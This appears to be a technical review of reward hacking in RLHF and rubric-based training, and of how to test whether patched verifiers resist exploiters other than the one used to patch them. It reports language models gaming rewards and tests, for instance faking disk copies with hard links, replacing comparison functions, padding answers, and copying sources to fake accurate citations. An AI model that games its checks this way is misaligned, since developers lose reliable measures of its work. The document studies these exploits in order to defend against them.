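Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed roughly 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level throughout.

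Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round, instead of only the latest ones, made the process more reliable. The older comparisons helped much as a hall of fame keeps a player from forgetting old opponents. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round also improved reliability. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover once they had over-optimized, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

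The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four under every combination of choices. Average scores also made the reward model look better than it was. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that, at high divergence, the two drifted apart again in every round.

Each round trained a policy afresh against the new reward model, so this was an adaptive attack. But in the main experiments, every policy came from the same small language model, with 410 million parameters, and used the same training algorithm. When the policies also started from the same weights, they probably explored much the same answers each round, and the reward model gained data on the kinds of answers they tended to produce. The experiments do not show how well the fourth reward model would hold up against a policy that writes differently,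 or against best-of-n sampling.

### Rubrics that change during training

A *rubric* replaces the reward model's single judgement with a list of written criteria. A language model acts as judge and marks each answer on each criterion, and the score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming the main risk of a treatment and 2 for citing a source, and takes away 2 for copying text word for word. An answer that does all three scores (3 + 2 − 2)/5 = 0.6.

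Developers can read a rubric and change one line of it, which they can't do with a reward model. But a policy can still exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the original. Strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the original on 78.4% without it, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including certain content. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate. A better judge would not have helped, because the judge was applying the rubric correctly.

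Developers can respond to reward hacking by adding criteria against the hacks they have already seen. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model on thousands of rubrics and, by one summary of their paper, added "defense rubrics" against observed habits such as sycophancy (flattering the user). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) classes their method among those that keep a fixed rubric for each prompt, so they presumably added the defense rubrics between stages of training rather than at every step. Such a criterion covers what one policy has done, and the procedure doesn't require testing it on a second policy.

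Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, revise the rubric continuously. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question has a permanent set of initial criteria, usually written by a language model after a web search. During training, the system repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes several reports on a question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports and the current criteria, and proposes new ones. Positive criteria reward strengths that appear in some of the reports. Negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying whole passages from a source to make the citations look accurate.
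3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, marks each report.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by how much the marks vary and keeps only the top ones.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Using only the initial criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the gain did not come only from satisfying GPT-4.1's criteria.

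These results evaluate the policy but don't show whether the finished rubric would work for another one. Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, and after 1,000 steps the average was only 1.3 points lower. That swap changed the judge, not the model being trained. In their main experiments, each run with evolving criteria built its own set of criteria, and no second policy trained against a finished set.

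The rule for deleting criteria makes such a test more important. Training uses only the differences between reports on the same question, so a criterion on which they all get the same mark has no effect at that step. Deleting it saves money, but the system will eventually delete negative criteria that work, too. For example, once the policy stops copying, every report gets the same mark for copying, so the system deletes that criterion.

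It may even do so too early. Suppose there are eight reports per question and the policy still copies in one report out of five. The chance that none of the eight reports contains copying is 0.8⁸, or 17%, each time the question comes up. If the policy copies in one report out of twenty, the chance is 66%. GPT-4.1 can propose the criterion again if copying reappears in the reports it reads, but a new policy trained against the final list might face no penalty for copying.

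*AMARIS* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Its rubric has fixed anchor criteria and a separate set that changes, and the system records lessons from past revisions. One example in its instructions is that a criterion for wit is prone to "sarcasm hacks". Such a record could keep what the current list has dropped available for the next policy.

### Patching rules written for people

Laws and contracts are also written specifications, and people have long exploited their loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulates 72 rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules from before anyone closed certain known loopholes. A policy reads the rules and writes a plan, then another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions and calculates the outcome.

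After each round of training, the system turns every successful exploit into a written patch and adds it to the rules. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward, and a valid plan that beats the best score so far gets a bonus. Training therefore strongly rewards the policy for finding whatever the patches have missed.

For five of the real rule systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

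| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Known real amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The patches had some effect, since later exploits usually scored lower than the best early ones, but the policy kept finding new loopholes. Liu and colleagues report that many patches addressed an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism, and that later plans often used the same mechanism in language that complied with the patches. They give drug patents and credit cards as examples.

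The drug-patent patches suggest how this happens. The first stopped patent holders from repeatedly delaying a generic competitor's approval by 30 months. The next ones limited deals that kept competitors off the market, and later ones restricted the extra protection companies could get by reformulating a drug. All three tactics postpone competition from cheaper drugs, and a patch against one leaves the others available. The United States took a similar route, with a 2003 law against repeated delays and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on the deals.

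Liu and colleagues measured the depth of a loophole by the number of independent patches needed to close it and by whether it survived five rounds in a shared "arena", where patches against many exploits accumulated in one pool. They compared loopholes found by reinforcement learning with those found by EvoPrompt, in which a language model combines and mutates earlier attempts without changing its weights. Both kinds needed about the same number of patches, so counting patches alone would have made the two methods look equally hard to defend against. But the loopholes from reinforcement learning survived much longer in the arena. Many of EvoPrompt's loopholes had looked independent but were closed together as the shared patches accumulated.

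These measures do not show what share of the patches were shallow, and the evidence for the claim about unchanged mechanisms comes mainly from the content of later plans. Liu and colleagues checked one of their automated judges against people, who agreed with it on 93 of 100 cases. But that check covered whether a plan matched a real amendment, not whether a patch had closed the underlying mechanism.

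The loop also doesn't include an honest solver. In the last round, the pass rate was 0% for four of the five rule systems and 17% for airline tickets. If this is the share of plans that complied with the patches, the patches may have closed the loopholes, or they may have made the rules so strict that they would reject most legitimate plans too.

The results again depended on the tester. Liu and colleagues gave the same starting model a growing list of patches in its prompt, without training it. Across the 32 real rule systems, the prompted model rediscovered an average of 43% of the known amendments, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning. On two sets of invented rules with planted loopholes, the gap shrank to about 5 percentage points in the first and 1 in the second. On the second set, sampling many plans at once did better than both methods, finding 61% of the loopholes, compared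 with 52% for reinforcement learning. A policy in training seems to be the stronger tester when closing one loophole leaves others to find.

They repeated the training with four other language models, and all four found loopholes. But each model faced only the patches that its own exploits had produced, never the finished rules from another model's training.

### Revising for the current policy or the next

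The argument for continual revision is that a specification has to work on the answers a policy writes now. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, and a policy's answers become less like them as it learns. For rubrics, *CARE* (2026) distinguishes a flawed criterion, which has a loophole, from incomplete coverage, where no criterion addresses a new kind of hacking. It recommends rewriting or adding criteria as hacking appears, because a list written in advance cannot cover everything a policy will learn to do. Wolf and colleagues and Shao and colleagues measured improvements that support continual revision.

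The argument against revising with a single policy is that each revision responds to what that policy has already done. By the time a criterion penalising a behaviour is added, training may have rewarded that behaviour for many steps. The revisions also track what that policy usually does, so they do little to address exploits it seldom tries.

Overfitting to one policy matters more if someone will use the specification again. A rubric that developers discard when training ends needs to suit only that policy. But developers may keep a reward model to train the next language model, or publish a rubric for others to use. Shao and colleagues released both their rubrics and their training code. The released rubrics are fitted to DR Tulu, so another team would have to rerun the code to get criteria fitted to its own policy.

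Two alternatives depend less on the policy in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins, which avoids the delay but still relies on the method used to find them. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random subset of criteria at each step, so the policy cannot optimize against a fixed set. This makes individual criteria harder to exploit but does not add missing ones.

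The next policy may also have more practice at finding loopholes. Liu and colleagues tested policies trained only on the real rule systems on the two invented sets. The best of these found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained directly on those sets. Choosing the best version afterwards inflates the result, but the policies trained on the invented rules, whose exploits had produced the patches there, were still not the strongest test available.

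## Signs that a specification was hardened only against its tester

An exploiter's failures alone do not show whether a specification has become hard to cheat in general or only for that exploiter. The experiments on benchmarks, Go and image classifiers suggest six signs of the latter.

### Six signs and how to test for them

The most direct sign is that the in-loop exploiter fails while a held-out one from another family succeeds. Developers can check for this by running both against the original and patched specifications and comparing how far each success rate fell. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 61% both before and after two rounds of patches, although Zhong and colleagues' in-loop exploiter could no longer find any attacks.

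The held-out exploiter needs explicit instructions to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of exploit in coding problems and then testing them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen cheated in fewer than 5%. Testing a verifier with an uninstructed Qwen model would therefore mostly measure how rarely Qwen cheats unprompted.

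Patching can also lower the success rate per attempt while leaving most tasks exploitable. After patching on KernelBench, GPT-5.6-Sol with access to the source succeeded in 62.9% of attempts but on 90.6% of tasks, according to Zeng and colleagues. Developers should report both figures and the number of attempts per task, then test how the results change with more attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed. If 20% of tasks are always exploitable and the rest never are, ten attempts per task will still find exploits on only 20% of tasks. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success on every task, ten attempts will find exploits on about 89% of tasks. The second case is worse for training, where a policy makes thousands of attempts.

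Another sign is that a blind tester runs out of exploits early while a better-informed one keeps finding them. Developers can check for this by showing the same exploiter the verifier's source after its blind attacks have failed. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of verifier-aware attempts after patches written against a blind hacker, compared with 63.1% after patches written against a hacker that could read the source. Zhong and colleagues instead withdraw access for the last rounds, to certify the verifier against the blind attackers it is meant to face. This is reasonable after many informed rounds, but a failed blind attack should not override a successful informed attack on the same version. Zeng and colleagues' stopping rule avoids a similar mistake by not counting three failures if any earlier attack on the current version reached the target reward.

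A patch may block a specific exploit instead of checking the property that the exploit violated. One task in Zeng and colleagues' audit involved a script for cloning a disk image. An agent replaced the script with a command that created a hard link, a second name for the same file. The verifier only checked that the new file existed and had the same contents as the old one, so the exploit passed. A patch that rejects hard links would stop this exploit, but a symbolic link, which points to the original file, might still pass. A better patch would change a byte of the original and check that the copy stayed the same, because the task asked for an independent copy.

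Developers can test whether a patch is too literal by asking someone who has seen the exploit, but not the patch, to write several variants that use the same mechanism with different files, functions or wording. One repair on the Astropy task protected the tests but kept a comparison function that submissions could replace, and Opus beat the repair in all three attempts.

If a little retraining restores the attack, the patches have blocked particular moves and left the weakness in place. Developers can test this by continuing to train the in-loop exploiter against the patched version and tracking its success rate. Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised an adversary's success rate in Go from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. Where training is too expensive, developers can instead use an exploiter that receives its score after each attempt and can revise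 its submission, though this is probably a weaker test.

The last sign is that the specification rejects honest solutions in an unfamiliar style. To check for this, developers can collect honest solutions from several model families, and from people if possible, run them against every version of the specification, and report each group separately. In round 11 of the KernelBench loop, the verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels and 22% of Opus's. This sign is weaker evidence about exploits than the others, since a verifier can be too strict and still be hard to cheat, but it does show that the developers checked the patches against too narrow a sample.

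### Checks from research on image classifiers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing defences of image classifiers. Each item was included because it would have exposed flaws in several published evaluations. Many items are checks for results that should be impossible, and they develop five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed a year earlier. For example, an attacker with more information or a larger budget can always do what a weaker attacker does, so if the stronger attack succeeds less often, it is not working properly, and its failures are not evidence that the defence is good.

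| Check on an image classifier | Equivalent for a reward or test | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one | An exploiter that can revise its failures should beat one with a single try | Yes |
| Attacks with full access should beat attacks without it | Verifier-aware attacks should beat blind ones | Mostly |
| With no limit on changes to the image, attacks should always succeed | An exploiter with permission to write the score itself should always succeed | Yes |
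| Random changes should not succeed where a search fails | Empty files and constant answers should not pass where an exploiter fails | Yes |
| Allowing larger changes should increase success | Allowing more time, attempts or permissions should increase success | Yes |
| Doubling the number of steps should not increase success | Doubling the number of attempts should reveal few new exploits | Yes, but it is hard to satisfy |
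| A new attack should work on defences known to be broken | An exploiter should find holes that developers planted | Yes |
| Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not | None for a verifier written as code, which usually has no gradients | No |

Extra information in a prompt changes what a language model tries, so an informed model may not do better than an uninformed one as an attacker. After separation on Terminal Bench, for example, Opus 5 did worse with hints than without. Developers should run both kinds of attack and count a task as exploitable if either succeeds.

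Developers can check how good an exploiter is by testing it on verifiers with planted weaknesses. EleutherAI's collection has 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own deliberately weak verifier, and one secure verifier. If an exploiter misses most of the planted weaknesses, its failure to break another specification is weak evidence that the specification is sound. In EleutherAI's training runs, some programs that passed a weak verifier and failed the secure one were honest attempts with bugs, so a difference between the two scores did not always mean cheating.

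A similar consistency check applies to successive versions of a specification. If patches only add restrictions, an exploit that fails against one version should also fail against the next. Against the relaxed KernelBench verifiers, Gemini's unhinted success rate rose from 2% at round 2 to 61% at round 5. Such a rise means a later edit reopened a loophole or an earlier version was blocking attacks for the wrong reason.

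Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest available. It is probably no longer the strongest, because training has tuned the defence against it. The same problem arises when developers patch a specification against their best exploiter and then use that exploiter for the final test. Testing with several near-identical attacks is not much better.

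When developers use several exploiters, they should count a task as exploitable if any of the exploiters can cheat on it. Suppose exploiter A can cheat on 20 tasks out of 100 and exploiter B on 20 others. Their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who knows both methods can cheat on 40% of the tasks.

For defences that refuse suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend also plotting how many ordinary inputs are refused at each suspicion cutoff. Many verifiers have a similar cutoff, and where it is set affects the results. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' final test counted a reported speedup of 12x or more as cheating, although the loop used 10x. A few submissions between 10x and 12x had saved time by using lower numerical precision, which was arguably legitimate.

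The checklist works better for finding bad evaluations than for certifying good ones. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would pass all of them, and the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences then known, did not pass them all. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test, although some faulty defences show none of them.

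Many researchers now use a fixed set of attacks instead. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist as its reason for testing with AutoAttack, which uses the same settings every time and automatically checks whether its attacks have run long enough. The closest equivalent in the benchmark experiments is a list of known exploits to give as hints. A fixed set makes results easy to compare, but it is not an adaptive attack, and developers can patch against a published list as easily as against one exploiter.

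### How much a run of failures shows

An exploiter that succeeds in 30% of its attempts will fail three times in a row with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Both hacker-fixer loops stop after three failures, which gives a *p* of 63%, so the stopping rule alone excludes very little. The 49 failures in the KernelBench tests give a *p* of about 6%, and reaching 5% would take 59 failures.

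Repeating the three-failure rule after every patch makes it weaker. Suppose the patches do nothing and the exploiter keeps its 30% chance of success. Each round then has a 34% chance of ending in three failures, so developers who run up to ten rounds have a 1 − 0.657¹⁰, or 98.5%, chance of declaring the task robust. Even if the exploiter succeeds in 60% of its attempts, that chance is 48%. Developers can avoid this by treating three failures only as a reason to stop patching, then running a separate test whose size they chose in advance.

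The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't if the exploiter reads summaries of its failures or keeps repeating a single idea. Testing many tasks doesn't solve this problem. If three attempts on each of 100 tasks all fail, the average success rate is probably below 1%, but a few tasks could still have rates of 30% or more.

These limits apply only to the exploiter that made the attempts, with the same prompt, access and version of the specification. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it and then use it at will.

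### Reading a table of versions and exploiters

A table with a row for each version and a column for each exploiter shows several of the signs at once. In the invented example below, the patch writers use exploiter A's attacks from the start, add B's for version 3, and never use C's. Each cell covers two attempts at each of 100 tasks. For the "A retrained" column, A trained further against each version before attempting the tasks.

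| Version | Change | A | B | C | A retrained | Honest, A's family | Honest, B's family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60% | 54% | 48% | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| 1 | Patches for A's exploits | 22% | 50% | 46% | 75% | 95% | 92% |
| 2 | More patches for A's exploits | 0% | 37% | 45% | 66% | 95% | 68% |
| 3 | Patches for B's exploits, and one strict patch relaxed | 0% | 4% | 31% | 40% | 94% | 91% |
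| 4 | Verifier moved out of the submission's reach | 0% | 2% | 7% | 12% | 94% | 91% |

A developer who looked only at A's column would stop at version 2, because A had failed 200 times, which implies a success rate of at most about 1.5%. But C still succeeded in 45% of attempts, and A recovered to 66% with more training.

The new patches in version 2 probably lowered B's rate from 50% to 37% by rejecting B's style of program, whether or not it cheated. The share of honest solutions accepted from B's family fell by the same proportion, about 26%, from 92% to 68%.

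At version 3, B's rate fell to 4% because the developers had patched what B found. Like A's zero, that figure is now a poor estimate of how an unfamiliar exploiter would do. C's rate, which was still 31%, is a better estimate.

Version 4 is different because it sharply lowered the rates of both C and the retrained A, although neither had supplied an exploit for it. A change that helps against exploiters that did not prompt it has probably removed something that many exploits had in common. The developers are fitting the specification to their testers when each change mainly lowers the rate of the exploiter that prompted it.

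### How a held-out exploiter wears out

The *holdout data* that statisticians set aside to check a model similarly become less reliable with reuse. If analysts look at the result, adjust the model and check again, the model begins to depend on those data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to reduce this problem by restricting what each check reveals.

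Their method, Thresholdout, stands between the analysts and the holdout data:

1. The analysts submit a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates its average on the training data and on the holdout data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, it returns the training average. The analysts learn only that the two roughly agree.
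4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With enough holdout data, the analysts can make a very large number of checks, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

The paper makes a related argument by counting possible answers. Analysts who have received *k* bits about the holdout data could have seen at most 2*ᵏ* sets of answers, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. Suppose developers have stored a sample of C's attacks, and a version they wrote without consulting the sample has a 0.1% chance of looking much safer than it is. If they learn only "pass" or "fail" for each of five versions, the chance for the sixth is at most 32 × 0.1%, or 3.2%. A full record of a single exploit may contain thousands of bits, which makes the limit useless,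 and a fixer that reads the record can write a patch for exactly that attack.

Using C's exploits to write patches causes two problems. First, the stored attacks are no longer a fair sample of C's behaviour, which the developers can correct by collecting new ones. Second, C is no longer a good stand-in for other exploiters, because the patches now cover the holes that C tends to find. New attacks by C will correctly measure its lower success rate, but they cannot make C a good stand-in again. Dwork and colleagues' guarantees cover only the first problem, since they assume that the holdout data come from the same source as the cases of interest.

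Developers can keep C useful as a test for longer by not showing its exploits to whoever writes the patches. If C's success rate is too high, they can give A the source code, more attempts or further training until A finds the holes itself. Deciding to continue still reveals something about C, but far less than its exploits would.

Developers will eventually need a new exploiter. If they have only three, they can harden the specification with two and test it with the third, doing this for each of the three pairs. The three tests show how well the patching method works against exploiters that weren't used in the patching. But if the developers then harden a final version with all three, they will have no unused exploiter left to test it.

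With language models, the extra runs need not be expensive. Zeng and colleagues estimate model costs of $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. At the Terminal Bench rate, three rotated runs and a final one would cost about $610, though the estimates leave out some of the judging and review, and stronger hackers would cost more. It is harder to find exploiters that search differently, because a new release from a family already in the loop may add little. In Go, the main constraint is computation, since finding the attacks over nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

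### What a developer can claim

Carlini and colleagues ask the developers of a defence to state a *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For a patched specification, a defensible claim names the exploiter and whether its exploits contributed to the patches. It also says what the exploiter could read and change, how many attempts or how much training it had, and what it found. For version 4 in the invented table, the developers could write:

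> Exploiter C contributed to none of the patches. We told it to cheat but did not show it the verifier's source. It made two attempts on each of 100 tasks and succeeded in 14 of the 200 attempts, on 11 tasks. After further training against this version, Exploiter A succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts. The verifier accepted 94% of honest solutions from A's family and 91% from B's.

Someone who plans to train a policy on this specification can see that the 14 successes came from an exploiter that did not learn from its scores, and may decide that A's 24 are the better guide.

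The description of what an exploiter can access needs careful wording, because developers may rely on secrets that do not last. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers will learn how a defence works, and accept a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random test inputs meet both conditions if the verifier generates new ones each time. A fixed set of hidden tests may meet neither, since writing new tests takes work and a policy that receives a score for every attempt can gradually learn what they check.

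Tseng and colleagues suggest three ways to express the budget: whether an attack can make a program blunder where a person would not, how much training the attacker needs, and whether the program resists better with more computing time. The first two apply directly to verifiers. Developers can report whether a competent reviewer would have caught the surviving exploits, and how much training it took to find them. The third applies mainly to learned judges that can spend more computation on each answer.

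A successful attack refutes only the claim it tests. If the developers claimed robustness against blind attackers, a verifier-aware exploit shows a limit of the specification but does not contradict them. It also does not show that the patches are worthless. Tramèr and colleagues said that some techniques from the thirteen defences they attacked might still improve robustness, but that showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation.

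Other people can do that evaluation more easily if the developers publish the patched specification and the code that runs it. When Athalye and colleagues examined defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
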